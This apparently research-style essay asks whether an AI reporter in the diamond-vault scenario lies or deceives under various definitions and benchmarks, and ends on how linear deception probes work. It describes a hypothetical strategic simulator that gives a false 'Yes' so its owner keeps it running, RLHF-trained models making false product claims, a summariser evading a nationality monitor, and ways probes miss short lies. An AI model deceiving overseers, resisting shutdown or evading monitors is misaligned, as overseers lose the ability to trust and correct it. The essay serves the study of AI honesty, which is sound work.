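The table assumes that the system can make assertions and counts as one speaker. It counts a representation as a belief if the system generally uses it. It also assumes that the strategic simulator represents the truth and wants the owner to believe its reply. If belief were judged by behaviour instead, the verdicts on the uninformed simulator could be the same as those on the informed one.

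| Definition | Intent to deceive required? | Informed simulator | Uninformed simulator | Strategic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Yes | Not a lie | Not a lie | Lie |
| Carson's first definition | No | Lie | Lie, because it does not believe the reply | Lie |
| Sorensen | No | Lie | Lie, because it does not believe the reply | Lie |
| Fallis, revised | No, but the speaker must intend to communicate something false | Not a lie | Not a lie | Lie |
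| Wang and colleagues (Anthropic) | No | Lie, unless consistent replies count as sincere belief | Lie, if the system could recognise the mistake | Lie |
| Cooney and colleagues | No | Lie, if representing the theft counts as knowing that the reply is false | Not a lie | Lie |
| *Liars' Bench*, as defined | No | Lie | Not a lie | Lie |
| *Liars' Bench*, as labelled | No | Not labelled a lie | Not labelled a lie | Lie only if it answers correctly in the contrasting condition |
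| MASK, as defined | Yes | Not a lie | Not a lie | Lie |
| MASK, as scored | Not checked | Scored as honest but inaccurate | Scored as honest but inaccurate | Lie only if it answers the neutral questions correctly |

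## Whether the answer is deception: definitions based on intent or effect

A person can deceive without saying anything false, for example by leaving out a crucial fact, and on several of the definitions above, a person can lie without trying to deceive. So deciding whether the vault's reporter lies doesn't settle whether it deceives the owner. Most definitions of deception depend on why the speaker sent the signal, how it affected the listener's beliefs, or both.

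### Causing a false belief on purpose

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors, 2023) proposes a definition of deception for machines, which is roughly to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates this definition in a form that a program can check, using structural causal games, which are diagrams of who decides what, what each decision affects and what each player gains.

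They define the mental terms by behaviour. A player believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim was false. A player intends an outcome if it would not mind choosing another policy, were that outcome guaranteed anyway. A sender then deceives a target about a claim when three conditions hold:

- the sender intentionally causes the target's decision;
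- the target has a false belief about the claim;
- the sender does not believe the claim.

Their example is a war game. A signaller, which is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, knows its own strength and chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees the move and decides whether to attack, which benefits it only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for the move that suits its type, which is to retreat if it is weak. A weak signaller that retreats is attacked and gets 1 point. If it defends, it is taken for strong and gets 2, so it defends. If the opponent were never going to attack, whatever the move, the weak signaller would retreat, because retreating would earn 3 points and defending only 2. It therefore defends in order to prevent the attack, and it deceives the opponent about its strength.

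The same payoffs can describe a strategic simulator in the vault. It gets 2 points if the owner leaves it running and 1 point for an accurate reply. With the diamond gone, "Yes" earns 2 and "No" earns 1. If the owner had promised to leave it running whatever it said, "No" would earn 3, so the system says "Yes" to influence her decision. This meets all three conditions, because the system intends to influence her, she acts as though the diamond is there, and the system does not believe that it is.

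The owner's promise does not change an informed simulator's answer, because the promise is not evidence about the diamond. The simulator would output "Yes" even if the owner had already made up her mind or nobody were going to read the reply. Her decision is not a reason for the answer, so the condition about intent is not met and the reporter has not deceived her.

Running this as an experiment would require the extra point for accuracy. Without it, a strategic system that no longer gained from a false answer would also gain nothing by switching to a true one, and might keep saying "Yes".

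Checking whether the reply varies with the listener's beliefs would not be enough, because training might produce a simulator that predicts this particular owner rather than people in general. If she had heard drilling in the night and suspected a theft, this simulator would say "No", as she would. A strategic simulator would also take her suspicion into account, but as an added reason to say "Yes" and change her mind.

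The condition about the sender's own belief is harder to apply, because the result of the behavioural test depends on how the imagined evidence reaches the system. If evidence of the theft reached only the predictor, an informed simulator would answer as before, so it would not count as believing that the diamond is there. If the evidence appeared on camera, where a person would see it, the simulator would change its answer to "No", so it would count as believing its original answer. The verdict is the same either way, because the intent is missing.

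### Side-effects and steps towards a goal

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines the test of intent. Under its version, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends the payment, because he would not set the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He would still set it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend that loss. The test also counts the steps towards a goal. A robot sent for coffee intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist being switched off, because it would skip any step whose result was guaranteed without it.

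The owner's false belief could be a step toward a strategic simulator's goal or a side effect, depending on what the goal is. If the system needs her to believe the reply so that she leaves it running, her belief is a step and the system intends it. But the system may instead be aiming for a score based on whether its reply matches an answer she wrote down earlier. It would then still say "Yes" even if she were certain to hold the false belief anyway, because only "Yes" matches what she wrote. In that case her belief is a side effect, like Alice's car.

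The formal conditions and the rough definition give different results if the owner herself awards the point for a matching answer. The system intentionally causes her decision, she has a false belief about the diamond, and the system does not share that belief, so all three conditions hold. But she already had the false belief before the system replied, so the reply did not cause it. Someone who thinks that deceiving requires changing or sustaining a belief would want a stricter condition.

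Lawyers also recognise a broader notion, indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side-effects of what someone directly intended. It would include Alice's car, and the owner's belief if a score-seeking system foresaw it. It would not clearly include anything an informed simulator does, because that system need not compute what the owner will believe after hearing the reply.

The distinction matters for remedies too. Sahbane and colleagues tried path-specific objectives, a method that trains the signaller as though its move could not affect the opponent's decision. A weak signaller then had nothing to gain by bluffing and learned to retreat. But if a reporter is trained on labels that people wrote in advance, its replies already can't affect the labels, and training can still produce a human simulator. Their other method, shielding, blocks any policy that meets the three conditions,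 but it would not block an informed simulator.

If the planner in the vault's system rigged the camera because people would rate the resulting footage well, the rigging could be deception even though the reporter's later "Yes" is not.

### Whether training supplies the intent

The argument so far has treated the reporter as a finished system, but its policy came from a training process that does respond to consequences. This matters under one influential account of agency. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. A mouse that goes right because the cheese is usually there would go left if it learned that the cheese had been moved there. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Sahbane and colleagues use this account to define belief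 and intent.

On this account, a thermostat is not an agent by itself, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not, because nobody is updating it any more.

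They say "in general", and a strategic simulator could be an exception. Even with frozen weights, it can change its reply if someone tells it in the prompt that an inspector will check its answer tomorrow. An informed simulator would have to be retrained to do this.

If retraining counts, the system being judged is the reporter plus its training. Had the labellers opened the vault each morning before writing their answers, training on tampered nights would have penalised the simulator. The combined system therefore does adapt, but towards agreement with the labels. Training would not favour "Yes" if every possible reply were guaranteed to agree with them. It would still produce the same reporter if the owner were guaranteed to believe in the diamond whatever the reporter said, so her belief is a side-effect. The link between training and her belief is weaker still in ARC's basic set-up, because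 people judge the labelled cases correctly and the training loss therefore doesn't measure how anyone reacts to a false reassurance.

The verdict can change when people rate the replies after reading them and some raters are mistaken. The reward then depends on whether a rater judges the reply correct, so training strengthens whatever produces that judgement. If every reply were guaranteed to convince the raters, training would favour neither true nor false replies. By the test for intent, the combined system therefore intends to convince them, and when a reply is false, it convinces them of something false.

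This deceiver is strange because it includes the developers' own training procedure, and the developers are among the people it misleads. Within it, gradient descent selects the policy without containing a model of the vault, and the predictor, which does contain that model, doesn't select anything.

Kenton and colleagues argue that tests for goal-directed behaviour should often take into account how a system was created. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether a training set-up rewards misleading people. It is less useful for someone who wants to know what a deployed reporter is doing when it answers, which is what a detector that reads its activations has to rely on. When the informed simulator answers, it has no intention to deceive, regardless of how it was trained.

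### Inferring a deliberate attempt from answers

In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) take their definition from psychology. A language model deceives when it deliberately tries to hide or invent facts so that someone will form or keep a belief the model takes to be false. An informed simulator isn't deceptive under this definition because it makes no such attempt. But nobody can directly observe whether a model is acting deliberately, so the researchers infer it from two scores, which give a different result for the simulator than the definition does.

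Wu and colleagues give a model a list of invented people, facts about who can contact whom, and rules for passing a message along a chain. The model has to say whether one person can reach another. The *deceptive intention score* is the logarithm of the ratio between the model's accuracy when the answer is yes and its accuracy on equally hard questions when the answer is no. A large value in either direction is meant to indicate a hidden goal. The *deceptive behaviour score* is the probability that the model gets a long question wrong but, in the same conversation, correctly answers a shorter one that depends on the same fact. They also ask each question in a logically reversed form, to cancel out any preference for the word "yes".

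For most of the 16 models tested, both scores rose together as the questions became harder. More capable models did not always score lower.

Wu and colleagues accept that neither score is conclusive alone, because a lopsided pattern of errors could come from a systematic mistake, and a contradiction could come from a model guessing at questions that are too hard. They treat high values on both as strong evidence of deception. However, a human simulator could score high on both by copying people. Suppose, with invented figures, that people recognise 90 per cent of complete chains but only 60 per cent of broken ones, because they tend to assume that a missing link is there. The intention score is then ln(0.9 ÷ 0.6), or about 0.41. Suppose also that after half of their mistakes on broken chains, they correctly answer a short question about the missing link. The behaviour score is then 0.4 ×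 0.5 = 0.2. A system that accurately predicted these people's answers would get the same two scores without trying to make anyone believe anything.

In the vault, by contrast, an observer who has seen the footage thinks that the diamond is there, that the pedestal is occupied and that no robber has left with anything. If a reporter predicts these answers, its answers never contradict each other, so its behaviour score stays low, as a hallucination's does in the scheme of Wu and colleagues. The scores therefore depend on whether people's mistakes are consistent, not on whether the system is trying to deceive.

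### Benefit to the sender

Other researchers avoid the question of intent. *AI Deception*, a 2025 survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues, bases its definition on theories of animal signalling. Under this definition, a signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's, acts rationally on it, and so brings the sender an actual or potential benefit. The sender doesn't need anything like a mind, but it must have a belief in some sense. Smith and colleagues, citing a 2023 survey by Park and colleagues among others, stay closer to intent. They define strategic deception as systematically *attempting* to cause a false belief in order to accomplish some outcome.

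Under the functional definition, whether the answer is deception depends on what the reporter gains. The gain cannot be a reward, because a deployed system no longer receives any. Continued use is more plausible, and Chen and colleagues list it as a benefit, along with positive evaluations. If continued use counts, the informed simulator's "Yes" is deception, because the owner's belief contradicts the predictor's estimate of 0.03, that belief makes it reasonable for her to leave everything as it is, and she keeps using the system.

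But the same mechanism can also lead an owner to replace a working security system. Suppose a faulty camera shows an empty pedestal while the diamond is safe. A person would conclude that someone had stolen it, so the reporter answers that it is gone, and the owner replaces the system. The functional definition would classify the reassuring error as deception but not the alarming one, although the reporter predicted a person's answer in both cases.

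Chen and colleagues anticipate a version of this problem, since they don't want to call hallucinations that happen to please users deception. They propose three signs that an error has become a strategy: it becomes more likely as the reward for it increases, it recurs reliably in similar contexts, and it measurably changes what receivers believe and do. The simulator's error recurs reliably and can change what the owner does. But if an experimenter raised the reward for "Yes" without changing the footage, "Yes" would not become more likely. So on the stricter reading, the simulator's answer counts as a mistake that happens to help, not as deception.

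Someone who only watched the system for a year might still think it was following a strategy. The planner picks actions whose footage people would rate well, so misleading footage will usually make things look better than they are. Most of the reporter's errors would then favour leaving the system on. To find out whether this benefit contributes to the errors, one has to vary it separately from the footage.

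### Measuring what the listener ends up believing

A researcher could also leave the sender out of it and measure the listener. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, do this with a measure called belief misalignment. They describe the world as a list of facts, φ, each of which is either true (1) or false (0), and estimate the listener's belief *b* about each fact before and after the conversation. If the speaker makes *n* statements, the score is

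(distance from φ to final *b* − distance from φ to initial *b*) ÷ *n*,

where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all the facts. A positive score means that the conversation left the listener further from the truth.

In one example, a seller truthfully describes a house to a buyer who starts with two of five facts wrong and ends with none wrong. The seller makes three statements, so the score is (0 − 2) ÷ 3, or about −0.67. In another, a charity worker says nothing false to a donor but avoids mentioning that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. The donor comes away believing that it has, and the score is 0.25. Counting deceptive statements would give that conversation a zero, so the belief-based score detects omissions that a sentence-by-sentence check misses.

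The experiments paired two language models, a speaker with private information and a trusting listener, in four tasks: selling a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for charity and bargaining over items. Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.738 for a measure of how far the listener's beliefs moved in any direction, and between 0.584 and 0.672 for three measures based on the speaker's statements. The difference between the top two measures is not large given so few dialogues, but people's judgements do seem to follow the effect on the listener quite closely.

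Eight models that were not instructed to deceive scored an average of 0.41 on a scale normalised to run from 0 to 1. On the house-selling task, a base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.20 and the version tuned to follow instructions scored 0.67. These scores are better for comparing models than for judging how much any of them deceives. Raw scores on the house-selling task generally ran from −1 to 0.5, so if the normalisation linearly rescales this range, a conversation that left the buyer's beliefs as accurate as before would score about 0.67. The paper's headline claim, that models deceive in roughly 26 per cent of turns, matches a different measure's average across the four tasks. For that measure, a judging model counts deceptive statements.

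Applied to the vault, the measure gives a surprising result. The owner had already put the probability that the diamond is present at 0.96, from the footage. Suppose that she thinks the reporter is right nine times out of ten, whichever answer is true. After hearing "Yes", she should move to

(0.96 × 0.9) ÷ (0.96 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1) ≈ 0.995.

The truth is 0, so the reply moves her belief about 0.035 further from it. In their worked examples, Abdulhai and colleagues record each belief as 0 or 1. On that scale, her belief was already 1 because the camera had misled her, and it stays at 1 when the reporter agrees, so the reply scores zero.

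That seems too lenient, because an honest "No" would have lowered her belief to about 0.73 and probably led her to look. Some philosophers count keeping someone in a false belief as deception, and the definition used by Wu and colleagues also includes maintaining a belief. Comparing her final belief with the one an honest answer would have given her would put the reporter's effect at about 0.27 instead of 0.035.

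Neither version distinguishes between the possible sources of the reply. An informed simulator, an uninformed one and a strategic one would all change her belief by the same amount, and so would a direct translator whose predictor had been fooled like everyone else. The measure also requires someone to know φ, and in a real disagreement case nobody does, except perhaps the system.

This also limits how far training on the measure could help. Abdulhai and colleagues used it as a penalty when training a smaller Llama model to sell houses, and its score fell to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the instruction-tuned version. They could apply the penalty because they had written the facts about each house themselves. The vault's developers could apply it only on nights when they knew what had happened. If people had judged those nights correctly, a simulator and a translator would both leave the listener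 with accurate beliefs, so the penalty would not favour either.

### Levels of deception in animals and machines

Biologists face a similar problem with animals, which mislead each other in ways that may or may not involve any thought about other minds. Smith and colleagues borrow Mitchell and Thompson's 1986 framework and reduce it to three levels.

- **Passive deception** comes from what a thing is. A stick insect looks like a twig to a predator and cannot stop looking like one.
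- **Conditioned deception** responds to circumstances but needs no model of the victim. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden, because whining has got it outside before.
- **Tactical deception** happens because of the effect it will have on another's mental state. A poker player bluffs so that the opponent will think the hand is strong and fold.

The dog might also be whining as a tactic. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, that is some evidence that the whining is a conditioned habit. They apply the same reasoning to models. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably reacting to the name rather than trying to make Alice believe something.

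The human simulator does not fit any of these levels. Unlike the stick insect, it changes its reply with the footage and the actions. It is not much like the dog either, because it can work out what a person would believe about a kind of tampering that never came up in training, which takes a detailed model of human reasoning. The poker player has such a model too, but uses it to choose the bluff that will work, whereas the simulator uses it to find the answer a person would give and then gives that answer.

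The sceptical-owner test can therefore go wrong in both directions. If the owner says only that she doesn't believe the reporter, an informed simulator may repeat "Yes", because her doubt is not evidence about the diamond, and it will look like the dog. If she explains that she heard drilling, it may switch to "No", because a person would take the drilling into account, and an experimenter looking for signs that the system tracks other minds will think it resembles the poker player. Smith and colleagues describe the difference in two ways. Their definition of the tactical level requires acting because of an effect on someone's mental state, but they also say the valuable distinction is between reacting to a cue and reacting to an inference about the target's state of mind. The simulator reacts to such an inference, but it doesn't choose its answer because of the effect on the owner's mental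 state.

A better experiment would keep the evidence fixed and change only what depends on the listener's belief, as the earlier example of the owner's promise did. Researchers may have misread similar behaviour before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares current research on AI scheming with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers concluded that apes were using syntax when the animals may only have been signing until food arrived.

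Even when a system does fool its overseer, it may be hard to tell whether its behaviour counts as deception. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications for another copy of itself, which decides whether to approve them. Its reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned this, or training may have left it with a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could tell.

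The table covers the case where the diamond is gone and the owner has already seen the rigged footage. The strategic simulator is assumed to represent the theft and to say "Yes" so that the owner will leave it running.

| Definition or measure | Informed simulator | Uninformed simulator | Strategic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, as Sahbane and colleagues restate it, applied to the deployed system | Not deception | Not deception | Deception |
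| The same definition, with the training process included | Deception only if training rewarded replies for convincing mistaken raters | Deception only if training rewarded replies for convincing mistaken raters | Deception |
| Wu and colleagues, as defined | Not deception | Not deception | Deception |
| Wu and colleagues, as scored | Low behaviour score, like a hallucination | Low behaviour score, like a hallucination | High behaviour score only if it answers a simpler question truthfully |
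| Chen and colleagues, functional definition | Deception, if continued use counts as a benefit | Unclear, because it has no belief about the diamond for the owner's to contradict | Deception |
| Chen and colleagues, with their signs of a strategy | Not deception | Not deception | Deception |
| Smith and colleagues, strategic deception | Not deception | Not deception | Deception |
| Levels of deception | Fits none of them | Fits none of them | Tactical |
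| Abdulhai and colleagues, belief misalignment | Close to zero | Close to zero | Close to zero |

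## Whether the answer is dishonest because it ignores the truth

An informed simulator's "Yes" is not deception under most definitions, because nothing in the system aims to mislead the owner. But people also blame speakers who have no such aim. A surveyor who calls a roof sound without looking at it may not want to fool the buyer, and may even be right, yet most buyers would think he had behaved dishonestly because the roof's condition had no effect on what he said. The vault's owner could similarly complain that the truth had no effect on her reporter's answer.

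### Speech that is indifferent to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of this fault in *On Bullshit* (1986). Frankfurt argues that a liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose and doesn't care whether it is true. The bullshitter's statement may be true, just as a counterfeit may be an exact copy of the real thing. He hides his "enterprise" from his listeners, who assume he is trying to describe the world when he is not.

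Frankfurt illustrates this with an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein. A friend who had just had her tonsils out told him she felt like a run-over dog, and he replied in disgust that she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt reads Wittgenstein as objecting that she hadn't tried to get the description right, which is a different fault from making a mistake.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) applied the idea to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They argued that a system built to predict likely words produces text that looks truthful without any concern for whether it is, so "hallucination" is a misleading name for its errors. They called speech soft bullshit if it merely lacks concern for truth, and hard bullshit if the speaker also tries to mislead the audience about what he is doing. They considered ChatGPT's output at least soft bullshit and, more controversially,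 suggested that it might be hard bullshit, because the system's design gives an impression of concern for truth. Other philosophers have since disputed the argument. It also doesn't transfer directly to the vault, because the predictor must track what happens to the diamond to forecast footage.

The reporter is only partly indifferent to the truth. If a thief had smashed the display case in full view of the camera, the reporter would have answered "No", whereas a salesman paid to keep the system installed might still have said "Yes". The reporter predicts the answer of a person who wants to know where the diamond is and weighs the evidence. Its answers are therefore accurate wherever people's are, but the truth affects them only through what people can see.

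The bare "Yes" misleads the owner about what the reporter is doing. She takes it as a report on the diamond, but it is a prediction of what an observer would think. However, Frankfurt holds that a bullshitter *tries* to deceive people about what he is doing, and the informed simulator doesn't try to do anything to its listener. Hicks and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT might get this intention from its designers. The vault's designers, however, wanted a reporter that would tell them what the predictor represents, so the simulator can't get the intention from them, and its reply is at most soft bullshit.

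### An index of indifference

*Machine Bullshit* turns Frankfurt's idea into a number. For each statement, *p* is the probability the model assigns to its being true, and *y* is 1 if the model claims that it is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = √(*q*(1 − *q*)) × (mean *p* when *y* = 1 − mean *p* when *y* = 0) ÷ *σ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of *p*, *q* is the share of statements that the model claims are true, and *r* is the correlation between belief and claim. If claims follow beliefs closely, *r* is near 1 and the index is near 0. A systematic liar has an *r* near −1, so its index is also near 0, and only the sign of *r* distinguishes it from a sincere speaker. An index near 1 means that claims are nearly unrelated to beliefs.

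In the main experiment, researchers controlled the information a shopping assistant had about a product. The cheapest item had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about the feature. The researchers compared models before and after training on human feedback that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. When the item lacked the feature, a Llama model with eight billion parameters claimed the item had it 11.8 per cent of the time before training and 67.9 per cent after. When the assistant had no information, the rate of this claim rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. The index rose by 0.285, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.216 to 0.355.

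The paper also gives GPT-4o-mini an index of 0.952 on a different set of scenarios, but this is weaker evidence. Those scenarios all contained unfavourable facts, so the model's beliefs probably varied little, which makes a correlation hard to interpret. The paper prints the correlation as −0.48, which would make the index 0.52. A misplaced decimal point would explain the discrepancy, since a correlation of −0.048 gives an index of 0.952.

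For a human simulator, the index depends heavily on which cases the researcher includes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the vault runs for 100 nights. The diamond is visibly safe on 80 of them, visibly stolen on 15, and stolen behind a rigged camera on 5. The predictor is certain and correct every night. The reporter answers "Yes" on 85 nights, including the 5 with the rigged camera, and *r* is

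√(0.85 × 0.15) × (80/85 − 0) ÷ 0.4 ≈ 0.84.

The index is then 0.16, which suggests a speaker who cares about the truth. If the researcher includes only the nights when the camera shows a diamond, the reporter always answers "Yes", so there are no denials to average and the index is undefined. If the researcher tests only disagreement cases, including some in which a faulty camera shows an empty pedestal although the diamond is safe, every reply contradicts the predictor and *r* is −1. The index is then 0, and the negative sign marks the reporter as a systematic liar, although it works the same way in all three tests.

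These calculations use the predictor's value of *p*. The researchers instead estimated *p* from the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. With that estimate, a human simulator's false "Yes" would look like an honest mistake, as it would under MASK.

### Judging the statement instead of the speaker

Another approach ignores beliefs and motives and checks only whether the statement is true. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system honest if it asserts only what it believes, and truthful if it mostly avoids asserting falsehoods. They propose basing standards mainly on truthfulness, partly because that doesn't require working out what a machine believes. They also worry that a rule requiring only honesty would encourage developers, or the training process, to produce systems that sincerely believe convenient falsehoods.

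Under a truthfulness standard, it also matters less whether the reporter or the whole system is the speaker. The company that built the system can be responsible for a falsehood the system as a whole could clearly have avoided, even if no single part contradicted its own beliefs.

Since nobody can avoid every error, Evans and colleagues propose a standard against *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. The system's reason for making the statement is irrelevant, and it may almost always decline to answer. Evaluators could establish negligence by comparing the statement with what similar AI systems would say in the same situation. For example, an AI system selling hats might claim that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent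 if nearly all comparable systems would have given a more accurate answer.

By this standard, the informed simulator's bare "Yes" is a negligent falsehood, because the predictor's estimate of 0.03 shows that the system could have recognised the error. Many belief-based definitions miss the uninformed simulator's "Yes", but this standard counts it as negligent too if comparable systems would have completed the computation. Evans and colleagues do not want the verdict to depend on the particular system's capability, since that would reward companies for deploying systems that seem weak.

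A standard against negligent falsehoods is much harder to enforce. Evaluators who watch the footage will agree with the reporter. If the theft comes to light a week later, they can conclude that the reply was false, but they still have to show that it was negligent. They could compare the reply with those of other systems, but if every developer trains on human labels, those systems may also be human simulators and also answer "Yes". Evans and colleagues foresee that systems in one domain might all make the same false claims, and suggest that evaluators build their own system for comparison. Here that system would have to be a direct translator, which developers don't know how to train reliably.

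The proposal notes that evaluators need to understand a topic at least as well as the systems they judge. Evans and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3 repeated common human misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. People can correct that error from outside, but they may have no way to correct one in the vault example.

Later researchers working on lie detection have mostly gone back to defining lies by what the system believes, as Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and MASK do. This brings back the problem of machine belief that Evans and colleagues wanted to avoid. Evans and colleagues also raise a political objection to their own approach, which is that whoever decides which statements are false could use that power for censorship or propaganda. They would therefore let a system make almost any claim, as long as it expressed suitably low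 confidence.

### Recklessness in the law of deceit

English law has long treated some false statements as fraudulent even if the speaker did not know they were false. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company issued a prospectus claiming that the company had the right to use steam power. This required the Board of Trade's consent, which the directors had assumed they would get, but the Board refused. An investor sued the directors for deceit. The House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, doesn't believe it, or is reckless about whether it is true. The directors won because they had honestly believed what they wrote.

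An honest belief defeats a claim for deceit even if the speaker was careless in forming it. A negligent falsehood, as Evans and colleagues define it, therefore need not be fraud. Criminal law used a similar idea of recklessness. Section 15(4) of the Theft Act 1968 covered deception "whether deliberate or reckless", until the Fraud Act 2006 repealed it from January 2007. A reckless defendant had to be aware that the statement might be untrue.

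If the whole system counts as the speaker and the 0.03 counts as a belief, the informed simulator makes a statement that it doesn't believe. The uninformed simulator has no belief about the diamond, so it doesn't believe its statement either. Both therefore seem to meet the mental condition from *Derry v Peek*. The tort of deceit is less strict than the traditional definition of lying about what the speaker must believe, but it still requires the speaker to intend someone to rely on the statement, and neither simulator has that intention.

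A developer is a more plausible defendant than the reporter. Suppose a company sells the reporter as a way to find out whether a diamond is safe, knowing that it might only predict what observers would think. The company intends buyers to rely on a claim it knows may be false. If the claim is false and a buyer loses money by relying on it, the case for recklessness is much stronger than any case based on the reporter's "Yes".

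### Saying that the reply is a prediction

Suppose the reporter does the same computation but replies, "A person watching this video would conclude yes." This statement is true. It is neither a lie nor a negligent falsehood, and the owner knows what kind of answer she is getting. Frankfurt makes a similar distinction in discussing bull sessions, informal conversations in which people try out opinions on religion, politics or sex. Their statements may have little to do with what they believe, but everyone understands this, so nobody is pretending otherwise.

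The disclosure also stops the reply from strengthening the owner's mistake. The bare "Yes" raised her estimate from 0.96 to about 0.995. With the disclosure, she learns only what someone else would conclude from the same video, so she has no reason to change her original estimate.

However, the disclosure removes only about 0.035 of the 0.27 difference between the effects of the bare reply and an honest "No". Most of the harm came from withholding what the predictor represents, and the new wording still withholds it.

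Evans and colleagues' narrow standard permits this omission because it almost never requires a system to volunteer information. The omission falls short of their broader ideal, under which systems are informative and avoid misleading people with true statements. *Machine Bullshit* suggests that such statements can do serious harm. It estimates how much different kinds of misleading language reduced the value customers got from their decisions. The effect of paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, went from −0.49 before training to −0.89 after, making it the most harmful kind measured. The informed simulator doesn't intend to mislead, so its reply isn't paltering in the full sense, but a customer can still make a bad decision based on a half-truth.

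The disclosed reply may also imply something false. The owner asked where the diamond was, and if the answer only covers what an observer would think, she may assume that the system has no better information. English courts have recognised such implications. In an 1884 case, the seller of a hotel called its tenant "most desirable" although he was behind with his rent. The Court of Appeal held that this was a misrepresentation, because an opinion can imply that the speaker knows facts that support it. Adding "but the system's own model may disagree" would remove the implication, but it still wouldn't tell the owner that the diamond was gone.

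The complaint about withholding is weaker for an uninformed simulator because it has not computed where the diamond is. It could have worked out an answer, but it has none to withhold. In both cases, developers can truthfully describe the reply as a prediction of human opinion only if they know the reporter works that way. If they aren't sure, they can attach a general warning to every reply, but users may learn to ignore it, as they ignore long terms of service.

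There is still a good argument that the disclosed reply is not dishonest. An encyclopedia relays informed opinion, and its editors aren't dishonest when the experts turn out to be wrong. Evans and colleagues see value in a similar system, one that acts like a knowledgeable journalist by reporting surveys and summarising arguments on questions it can't settle. Even a bare "Yes" may be honest if everyone already understands what the source does. Encyclopedia entries seldom begin with "experts believe", because readers know how editors compile them.

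I think this argument rebuts the charge of dishonesty, but it doesn't make the reporter a good source. People consult an encyclopedia because its contributors know more than they do, whereas the simulated observer has seen only what the owner has seen. An editor who finds strong evidence that an entry is wrong can also publish that evidence elsewhere. If the reporter doesn't report what the predictor represents about the diamond, the owner has no comparable way to learn it.

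## Why probes trained on deliberate deception may stay silent

The vault's owner would like a warning when the reporter falsely answers "Yes", whether or not people call that a lie. A deception probe looks promising because it reads the system's activations and doesn't depend on what the camera shows. But researchers usually make a probe's training examples by telling a model to deceive or giving it a reason to. An informed simulator has no such instruction or reason, so whether the probe reacts to its answer depends on what the probe learned to recognise.

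### Building a probe from an instruction to deceive

Several studies build on a probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues described in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues rebuilt it for a smaller model and set out the steps in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026).

The training data are simple facts, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. Each fact appears twice, once after a prompt telling the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and once after a prompt telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers insert the sentence themselves instead of letting the model choose its reply, and record the activations at each token in one layer. They discard the last five tokens, so a recording stops at around "The blue whale is the", before the word that makes the sentence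 true or false. The two recordings therefore cover the same words and differ only because of the prompt.

The researchers then fit a logistic regression, which finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best predict which prompt the model received. For an activation *x*, the estimate is

P(deceptive prompt) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*w*·*x* + *b*)))

where *w*·*x* is the weighted sum that any linear probe computes, and *w* gives the probe's direction.

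They score a whole reply by averaging over its tokens. This smooths out noise, but it can hide a short lie in a long answer. As an invented example, if five tokens in a 100-token reply contain the lie and score 4 each, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.2, so an alarm set at 0.5 would not go off. They also leave out the last five tokens, so a one-word "Yes" would leave nothing to score, and the vault's reporter would have to answer in a full sentence.

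The last step is to choose the threshold. A developer can score a large collection of harmless replies and set the threshold so that only 1 per cent of them exceed it. This needs no examples of real deception, but the probe then flags only replies that score higher than about 99 per cent of the harmless ones. If the harmless replies came from a human simulator, they would all be predictions of human opinion too. Anything that raised the scores of all its replies equally would raise the threshold by the same amount, so it could not by itself cause the probe to flag a reply.

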